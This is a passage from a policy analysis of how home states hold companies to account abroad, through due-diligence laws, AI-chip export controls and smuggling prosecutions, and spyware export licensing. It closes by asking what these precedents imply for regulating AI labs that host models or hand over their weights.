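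The courts have moved slowly, and at first they mostly ruled on procedure. Environmental groups sued the oil company Total in 2019 over a drilling project in Uganda and a pipeline through Tanzania. In February 2023 a Paris court refused to hear the claim, partly because the complaints had changed too much since the groups' formal notice. But in June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal allowed a climate case against Total to proceed, along with a case against the French utility EDF over a wind farm it had planned on Indigenous land in Mexico.

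The first judgment on the substance of a plan came in December 2023, against La Poste, the French postal service. A trade union had complained about undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The court ordered La Poste to map its risks more precisely and set up a real system for checking suppliers, but refused to dictate particular measures. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in June 2025. The workers in the case were in France. By then, eight years after the law passed, no French court had used the law to award damages to anyone abroad.

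Germany's supply chain act has applied since 2023, and since 2024 it has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. A government agency enforces the act and can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their worldwide turnover, but the act creates no new right to compensation. It defines the supply chain as running from raw materials to delivery to the final customer, so it does not cover what that customer does with the product. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the act's yearly reporting requirement and keep fines only for serious violations.

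### The EU directive after the cuts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) requires every member state to pass a similar law. The EU weakened the directive in February 2026, before companies had to comply, and the consolidated text contains the current rules.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
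| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Basis for compensation | A common EU rule on liability | Each country's own law |
| Companies must comply from | July 2027 for the largest | 26 July 2029 |

A company must exceed the thresholds for two years in a row, and separate tests apply to franchising and licensing groups. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). Reporting starts on 1 January 2030, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

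The change to liability matters most for people outside Europe. The 2024 text required every member state to make companies pay for damage caused by a careless or deliberate failure to prevent harm, and to apply that rule even where a foreign law would normally govern the case. The 2026 changes deleted both requirements. A European court would now usually decide the Nairobi patient's claim under Kenyan law, as an English court would. If she won under the applicable law because the company had neglected its due diligence, the directive would entitle her to full compensation but not punitive damages. She would have at least five years to sue, and the court could order the company to hand over evidence.

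She could also complain without suing. Companies must accept complaints from people they may have harmed, and anyone can submit a "substantiated concern" to a national supervisor. The supervisor can demand information, investigate, and order the company to stop a violation. This would suit the dissident well if the directive covers his kind of harm.

### Does the directive cover what users do?

The directive probably does not cover the dissident's case. A company has to look for harm in its own operations, in its subsidiaries and in its "chain of activities". That chain includes suppliers, but downstream it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf. A police force that buys access to a model does none of these things, and hosted access is a service, not a product. The directive also excludes the distribution of products under EU export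 controls once a government has authorised the export.

The patient has a better argument. A lab that runs a model on its own servers produces each answer itself, so her injury arguably came from the lab's own operations, which the directive covers wherever the effects occur. The directive supports her reading by listing changes to a company's "design and distribution practices" among the possible remedies, and by counting people directly affected by a company's products and services as stakeholders. The lab would reply that legislators deliberately kept customers out of the chain, so the company's operations can't include every consequence of its service. No court has ruled on the point, but her argument seems stronger than the lab's for answers that the model itself writes.

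The directive protects people who help to build a model much more clearly than people who use it, such as someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used a contractor in Nairobi whose workers took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text. Such a contractor is a supplier, so a lab covered by the directive would have to look for abuse there and try to prevent it.

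Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta exceed the turnover threshold for non-EU companies many times over because of their advertising businesses. Whether a company that sells little besides AI meets it depends on its European sales. If a tenth of its revenue came from the EU, it would need more than €15 billion in revenue worldwide. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, which probably put it near the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both exceed the threshold by 2029 if they keep growing.

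European labs face a different test, because the directive covers an EU company only if it has more than 5,000 employees as well as €1.5 billion in turnover. Mistral had only a few hundred employees in 2025, too few for either the directive or the French vigilance law. Unless Mistral grows enormously, the directive will bind the American labs that sell to Europeans but exempt the most prominent lab whose home state is the EU.

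## How well have export controls on AI chips been enforced?

Export controls let a government refuse a sale in advance, whereas due diligence statutes mostly leave the decision to sell with the company. The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have probably still taken several hundred thousand chips into China, even though the US government has collected some very large penalties and chips should be one of the easier things for a home state to track abroad. They are physical objects, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones.

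### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its control list describes items by their technical features, and for AI chips the main one is processing performance. The requirement also depends on the destination, so a chip that can go to Britain without a licence needs one for China. Under an end-use rule, a seller may need a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows the buyer will use the item in, say, a missile. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that nobody may supply with American items without a licence. It added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in May 2019.

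Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies it named. BIS then extended it to any company at least half owned by listed companies. But BIS (2025) suspended the extension for a year that November because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*.

The licence requirement still applies to an item after the first sale. If a dealer in Dubai buys an American chip and sells it on to China, the dealer is *re-exporting* it and needs an American licence. A sale between two companies in Malaysia can also require a licence, as can a change in how a company uses a chip it already has.

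The *foreign direct product rule* goes further and covers goods that have never been in the United States, if someone made them with American technology. Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan:

1. The Taiwanese factory uses machines and software that derive from American technology. If the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list, American export law applies to it as soon as it leaves the production line.
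2. The factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one meant for data centres, unless it can show otherwise in one of the ways BIS allows. BIS introduced this duty in January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.
3. The Singaporean company sells the chip to a data centre in Malaysia. Since November 2026 that sale has needed an American licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
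4. If the data centre later sells the chip to a company in China, it needs another licence.

In June 2026 the German company Bosch paid about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with German-made sensors and software. Miller & Chevalier explain that the subsidiaries had used chip-making equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of American technology. That is a much weaker link to the United States than territory or nationality, and a lawyer could fairly ask whether it amounts to the "genuine connection" in the 2018 Restatement. A multinational that depends on American suppliers and customers has little reason to test the point in court.

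### What a licensing agency can do that a court cannot

BIS has to show that a shipment lacked a required licence and, under some rules, that the seller knew who the buyer was or what the item was for. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt, unlike the dissident in the hypothetical lawsuit, who had to prove that the lab's model led the police to him. BIS can therefore act before any harm occurs, and it can cut off a company's supplies as well as fine it.

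In 2017, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and lying to investigators. The next year, the Commerce Department accused it of further false statements and banned it from receiving American exports (*Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order*, 2018). ZTE relied on American parts, and within a month it announced that its main operations had ceased. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow (Commerce Department, 2018).

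No damages award in the human rights cases came close to stopping a large company's business. But a government can trade away an export ban, whereas a victim who wins a judgment can usually insist on payment. President Trump had said in May that he was working with China's president to get ZTE "back into business, fast".

Penalties for export violations also go to the US Treasury, so they do not compensate people like the dissident. The main purpose of export controls is national security, so a sale to an abusive police force can be lawful, as Cisco's supporters said of the company's sales in China.

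### Penalties against companies

| Company | What it supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017, 2018) | Telecoms equipment to Iran and North Korea | $892 million paid under the first settlement; $1 billion plus $400 million in escrow under the second |
| Seagate (2023) | 7.4 million hard drives, worth $1.1 billion, to Huawei | $300 million |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip design tools and services, worth $45.3 million, to a Chinese military university | Over $140 million |
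| Applied Materials (2026) | Chip-making equipment re-exported without a licence from South Korea | About $252 million |
| Bosch (2026) | German-made sensors and software to Huawei | About $36 million |

The figure for ZTE's first settlement comes from Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018).

Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, is the clearest case of a company that risked getting caught. Only two other companies made such drives, and both stopped supplying Huawei when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in August 2020. Seagate kept selling for another year and became Huawei's only supplier. According to BIS (2023), the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales, so Seagate would not have made them if it had expected to be caught.

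In 2025, Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, paid a penalty of about three times what it had earned from illegal sales to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports that employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew the technology was going to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. Kharon, a research company, dates the sales to between 2015 and 2021, so the penalty came four years after the last of them.

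Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff decided the finished machines counted as foreign, but they relied on a test from customs law that does not appear in the export rules. BIS imposed the largest fine the statute allows, twice the value of the sales.

None of these penalties was for selling AI chips, but they show that the United States can punish an established company that sells under its own name and has assets or customers in America. Most people who smuggle Nvidia's chips do not operate this way.

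### The smuggling prosecutions

In the 2025 cases, prosecutors described networks of small companies that used false paperwork. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and its plea deal covers 1,776 Nvidia H100 chips that are thought to have reached China. A month later, prosecutors charged four people over Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly sold no real estate, despite its name, and exported 400 older chips.

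The 2026 cases involve far more money. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, one of its employees and an outside broker with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The broker has pleaded guilty and the co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In October the FBI arrested the owner of a California technology company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and sent servers through third countries, which Uko (2026) identifies as Malaysia and Singapore in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

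If the Super Micro charges are true, people inside an American manufacturer helped evade the controls. The failure would then have begun in the home state, where the government's powers to inspect and arrest are strongest.

Investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. That leaves some 50,000 chips unaccounted for, though nobody has proved they went to China.

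On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the Super Micro case and alleged that he had worked on Megaspeed's behalf. They also claim that the Super Micro co-founder told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

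Members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about export controls in early December, as Betz (2026) reports in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*. Nvidia says it is cooperating with investigators and has said before that China's military does not buy its chips. Congressional questioning has not established that Nvidia knew of any diversion when it made a sale.

### How many chips reached China?

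Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It measures computing power in units of one H100 chip and estimates the total in two ways.

It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations as missing or diverted in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It then reduced this total to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated, allowing for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had reached China. Finally, it increased the total to cover undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about a quarter had been discovered. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

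The other approach started with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and got about 700,000. It then combined the two approaches, which gave a median of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is equivalent to about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and roughly a third of China's.

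The range is wide mainly because it depends on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based that assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect about 25% and 33% of cases, respectively. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect, and a different detection rate would change the total a great deal.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS 2025). This is a count of chips, not H100 equivalents. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the think tank's figure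 and Epoch AI used its model of the Chinese market.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap of more than $3 billion in servers is hard to explain without a lot of smuggling, even though trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

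### A small agency with a slow rulebook

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the chip controls along with those on drones, firearms, laboratory equipment and many other goods. Its annual budget was about $191 million before 2026, and the servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth thirteen times that. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the smuggled chips allegedly passed.

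Congress gave BIS another $44 million for 2026, and BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers. It has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. Meanwhile, staff turnover and a long government shutdown slowed its work on licences, according to Miller & Chevalier.

Legal sales have also undercut the controls. After the first rules of October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just within the limits. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, told a House committee that officials understood the problem by that December but took until October 2023 to fix it. In the year between the first rules and the fix, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes other products.

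In January 2026 the government loosened some limits by starting to consider licences for certain chips case by case, on conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). For example, a company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells to customers in the United States.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing any. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include this kind of use.

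Rented computing is a large part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this supply comes from domestic companies and foreign data centres.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS clear power over such rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in the agency's existing authority. Without waiting for the bill to become law, BIS issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule avoids the gap by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the rental itself.

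Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

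"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100s. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as H100s, to train the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, which would be awkward for training a large model but practical for running one.

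Under the rule, a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence for that change of use, even if it bought its chips years earlier. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, but an inspector would have trouble telling from outside whether a rack of chips was recommending videos or training a language model.

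### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The interim rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

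Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence if the seller reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. The exemption is based on the assumption that American companies are safer customers, which is doubtful in some cases. A CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found US-based companies with Chinese owners leasing or selling chips to others in Southeast Asia. Sellers are supposed to check for Chinese ownership, but a company headquartered in California and owned by an individual in China could arguably still qualify.

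The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025, days before leaving office. That rule would have sorted every country into three tiers. Close allies would have needed no licence, most countries could have expected approval, and China and similar states could have expected refusal. It also covered the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule and never enforced it, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. The new rule keeps one important piece, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

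### Objections to the November rule

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to object. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so BIS, which must enforce it, was not its main author.

One complaint is that the rule is expensive to follow, because a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers and may have to keep Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. Morrison Foerster also call some of the rule's statements about past rentals "contestable", and a company that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 has reason to be annoyed. Still, the limit is high enough to spare small businesses. At about $25,000 a chip, 760 H100s cost about $19 million, and a company that rents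 out that many to one group of customers can afford to check who they are.

BIS's limited capacity is the more serious problem, because a licence requirement mostly burdens the companies that obey it if nobody checks compliance. BIS was already struggling to process licences and trace shipments, and it now also has to examine applications for five more countries and judge what happens inside data centres worldwide.

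A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that reveals their location, and would require exporters to report diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to none. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI oppose Cotton's bill, arguing that foreign customers would stop trusting American products, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That could happen, but of the proposals so far, Cotton's bill deals most directly with the main weakness in enforcement, which is that BIS loses track of a chip once it leaves the first buyer's warehouse.

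### Delay, cost and prevention

Export controls could make restricted chips more expensive for Chinese developers, slow those developers down, or stop them from getting the chips at all. The evidence is best for higher prices. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, brokers resold chips that had cost $180 million from the manufacturer for $230 million, or 28% more. In another, they resold chips that had cost $50 million for $103 million, about double.

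The case that export controls delayed Chinese labs' access to computing power is reasonable but less certain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that China's own chips had many defects and were spread among too many developers to train the largest models. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100 equivalents compares with about 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. Chinese labs would probably have had more computing power, and sooner, if they had been free to buy it.

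However, some of the shortage is China's own choice. After the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Washington granted licences for the more powerful H200 in May 2026, but sales of it in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. It is therefore hard to say how much of any Chinese delay the American controls caused.

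The controls have surely reduced the number of chips in China, and investigators have broken up some smuggling routes, but the evidence does not show that the controls have kept chips out. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about 140 times the number of chips that DeepSeek reported using to train its model. Controls evaded on this scale can hold back a whole country's industry, but they can't reliably keep one well-funded lab from getting the chips it needs.

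## Have exporting states controlled how surveillance software is used?

Commercial spyware is a closer precedent for AI models than chips are, because it is software that companies sell abroad to governments that may abuse it. Spyware such as Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone without the owner noticing and copies messages, contacts and location data. The buyer usually promises to use it only against terrorists and serious criminals, and the exporting state relies on that promise when it approves the sale. Governments have required licences for more of these sales since 2013. Some buyers have still kept breaking the promise, and exporting states have rarely done much about it.

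### The licensing rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states about which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) need an export licence. Its members include the United States and nearly all of the EU, but not China or Israel. It isn't a binding treaty, so each member writes the common list into its own law and decides each licence application itself.

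In December 2013, two years after the Arab uprisings exposed European sales of surveillance equipment to Libya and other dictatorships, the members added two kinds of technology to their control list. One entry covers systems that search the internet traffic of a whole national network and map a person's contacts. The other covers systems that deliver and control "intrusion software", meaning code that evades a device's defences to extract data or change how the device works.

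Security researchers objected that people use and share similar code when they test systems for flaws. The United States withdrew its first draft rule in 2015, Wassenaar members added exemptions for defensive work in 2017, and an American rule took effect only in 2022. A rule on AI models would face the same problem because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

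The EU has required licences for the Wassenaar items since the start of 2015. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation added a human rights clause for unlisted technology specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An exporter needs a licence if its government warns that the item may be meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks show such a purpose must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The clause therefore works only if the government or the exporter learns before the sale what a foreign security service plans to do with the technology.

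The clause probably doesn't cover a general-purpose language model, because nobody designed it specially for spying, but it probably would cover a version that a lab had adapted to pick out dissidents from intercepted messages.

The available figures suggest that governments seldom refused a licence. In 2017 journalists working with the Dutch outlet De Correspondent counted 317 licences for surveillance technology since 2014 and only 14 refusals, though some EU governments gave them no data. Germany was stricter about intrusion software. Its government said in June 2019 that it had licensed no exports of it since 2015, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports*, a case summary by the German civil rights group GFF. Yet the Berlin legal organisation ECCHR points out in *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* that new versions of FinSpy, a German program, kept turning up in Egypt,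 Myanmar and Turkey.

### Prosecutions in Germany and France

FinSpy came from FinFisher, a group of companies in Munich. In the summer of 2017 the software appeared in Turkey on a fake version of an opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for protesters. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports prosecutors' allegation that managers avoided the licensing rules by arranging the paperwork so that the Munich companies no longer seemed to serve customers outside the EU, while a team under a Munich manager went on developing the software. In 2015 the group allegedly signed a contract worth about $5 million to supply Turkey's secret service.

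GFF, ECCHR and two partners filed a criminal complaint about FinFisher in 2019. German prosecutors searched its offices in 2020 and later seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022 and closed. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged four former executives in May 2023. No verdict appears to have followed. The investigation put the company out of business, but almost five years after its software surfaced in Turkey.

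The French cases have moved even more slowly. The company Amesys agreed in 2007 to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting communications. Two human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, accusing Amesys of complicity in torture. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, the Paris prosecutor's office saw no grounds to investigate, but a judge opened an investigation. Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016, and they reportedly showed that the services had used the system to track, arrest and torture opponents. Judges charged the company and several of its staff in 2021. An appeals court confirmed the charges against Amesys and two executives in 2022, but the case was still under investigation in April 2025.

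Former Amesys executives ran a second company, Nexa, which sold a surveillance system to Egypt. FIDH, one of the groups behind the complaints, cites a French press report that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders to make that sale. Judges charged Nexa and four executives in 2021, but the Paris appeals court quashed the charges in December 2022 without closing the investigation (VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped*). Nexa Technologies (2024) denies that the product was spyware, saying it recorded which computers were in contact, not what people wrote. The company also says the sale went through French export control "and was not denied". If so, the French state could have stopped the sale but didn't, which makes it awkward for French courts to treat the sale as complicity in torture.

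The German charge is also easier to prove. Prosecutors in Munich need to show that the managers knowingly exported without a licence, whereas the French judges must connect a supplier to particular acts of torture.

### Israel's licences for NSO

Israel treats spyware as a defence export, so NSO needs the defence ministry's approval to sell Pegasus, but this requirement did not prevent abuse. In 2021, reporters coordinated by the organisation Forbidden Stories revealed that Pegasus users had targeted dozens of European activists, politicians and journalists. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. In *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), Brejza says that the operators took 85,000 messages from his phone and that national television broadcast altered versions of them.

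Israel tightened its rules that November. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, the government cut the number of countries to which companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. It also made buyers sign a promise that defined terrorism and serious crime in more detail.

The abuse continues. In September 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed a Pegasus infection in Serbia, its first confirmed case of the year (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). A month later, weeks before parliamentary elections, researchers named more confirmed and suspected targets, including a university rector who backed anti-government protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a property development linked to Donald Trump (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

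### Intellexa

Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, built his business in Cyprus and then Greece, where Israel's licensing rules had little force. His company, Intellexa, sells the Predator spyware. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes the group as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to sell Predator to Madagascar, a country with a record of repression, although the EU's new regulation was already in force.

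The same year, a financial journalist and an opposition party leader said someone had used Predator against them in Greece. On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives of offences including illegal access to computer systems. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The executives face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended their sentences pending appeal. In July eight victims sued Intellexa and people with alleged links to it for €1 million each (The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026)).

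The convictions were for spying on people inside Greece, so they offer little evidence of whether a home state will punish abuse in other countries. No one has identified who ordered the surveillance. The victims' lawyer says Dilian told an Israeli court that he had sold the program to Greek state authorities, according to *"Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*, a July report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

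### American sanctions

The United States put more pressure on NSO and Intellexa than their home states did. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, to its Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse any licence to supply them (Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021)). The credit rating agency Moody's soon warned that NSO might default on its debts. NSO survived and was still on the list when American investors took control of it in October 2025.

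The Commerce Department listed four Intellexa companies in July 2023. In 2024 the Treasury went further and froze any American assets of Dilian and several associates and companies. It removed three of the associates from its sanctions list in December 2025 but kept Dilian on it. The sanctions did not end the business. In 2025 researchers at the security company Recorded Future found signs of a previously unknown Predator customer in Mozambique.

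### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in California in 2019 after attackers used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a trial judge rejected this argument in 2020 and the Ninth Circuit did in 2021. NSO then argued that Pegasus's code was a state secret that it could not legally produce in the United States. Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm, says it won that dispute too.

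The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable in December 2024. The following May a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). The ban probably matters more than the money, because NSO had told Hamilton that a ban could put its "entire enterprise at risk".

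NSO is appealing the finding of liability, the ban and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*). Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). NSO filed a reply brief in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

The award goes to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones the attackers infected. Individual victims have had more trouble getting American courts to hear their cases. Salvadoran journalists sued NSO in California, but another judge dismissed their case because he thought it belonged elsewhere. EPIC, an American privacy group, counters that the attacks used servers in California and that NSO's witnesses managed to testify there in the WhatsApp trial. The Ninth Circuit revived the journalists' suit in July 2025.

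### Why the promises failed

Israel can't send inspectors into a foreign intelligence service to see whether it is keeping a promise. The buyer's legal system may not help either. Rijtano reports that the authorities in Spain and Hungary have cited national security to deny victims even basic information about the surveillance. Poland began to investigate seriously only after a change of government. Its prosecutors had charged nine people by December 2026.

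Secrecy makes it hard for an exporting state even to learn that a buyer has broken a promise. The target usually doesn't know about the surveillance, and the agency conducting it has strong reasons to hide it. Researchers who examined phones and journalists who obtained leaked data uncovered most of the known abuses, while licensing agencies uncovered few, if any.

Suppliers say they can't see what their customers do, but the evidence for this is weak. NSO has long maintained that only its clients operate Pegasus. In December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had "full access" to what the previous government collected (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk has published no proof, but Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery infrastructure and monitoring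 customers' systems. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that another supplier, Intellexa, could remotely access its customers' systems. American court filings unsealed in 2024 also show that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse. An exporting state could therefore have required suppliers, as a licence condition, to keep records of use and report violations.

Israel had diplomatic reasons to be less strict about surveillance exports. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the defence ministry had declined to renew Saudi Arabia's Pegasus licence because of abuse, and that the licence was restored after the Saudi crown prince called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Israel was then seeking closer relations with Arab states. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that Israeli officials had also seized documents from NSO in 2020 to keep them out of the WhatsApp case.

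A strict exporting state may also lose the company. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 entities involved in the spyware market across 42 countries. A company with subsidiaries in several of these countries can sign contracts wherever the rules are weakest, as FinFisher's managers allegedly pretended to do.

### Hosted models and installed weights

| Obstacle | Lab hosts the model | Customer has the weights |
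|---|---|---|
| The buyer is a government | Remains, but the lab can close the account | Remains, and the lab can only stop updates and support |
| Use is secret | Much weaker, because requests pass through the lab's servers | Remains |
| The home state wants the buyer's goodwill | Remains | Remains |
| Suppliers move | Weaker, because a frontier lab needs huge data centres and investors | Weaker for the lab, but the buyer can easily copy the weights |

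A lab that hosts its own model can't plausibly claim to have no access to what its customers do. Its home state could require it to keep logs, look for abuse and close accounts, without the foreign government's cooperation. The logs would not always reveal abuse, because a request to summarise a man's messages looks much the same whether he is a trafficker or a journalist. Some labs also agree not to keep certain business customers' requests, so a home state that wanted usable evidence would have to restrict those agreements.

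Hosting does not change the home state's motives. If the US government wanted a military base or trade deal from the police force's government, it could ignore the logs, just as Israel overlooked Saudi Arabia's record.

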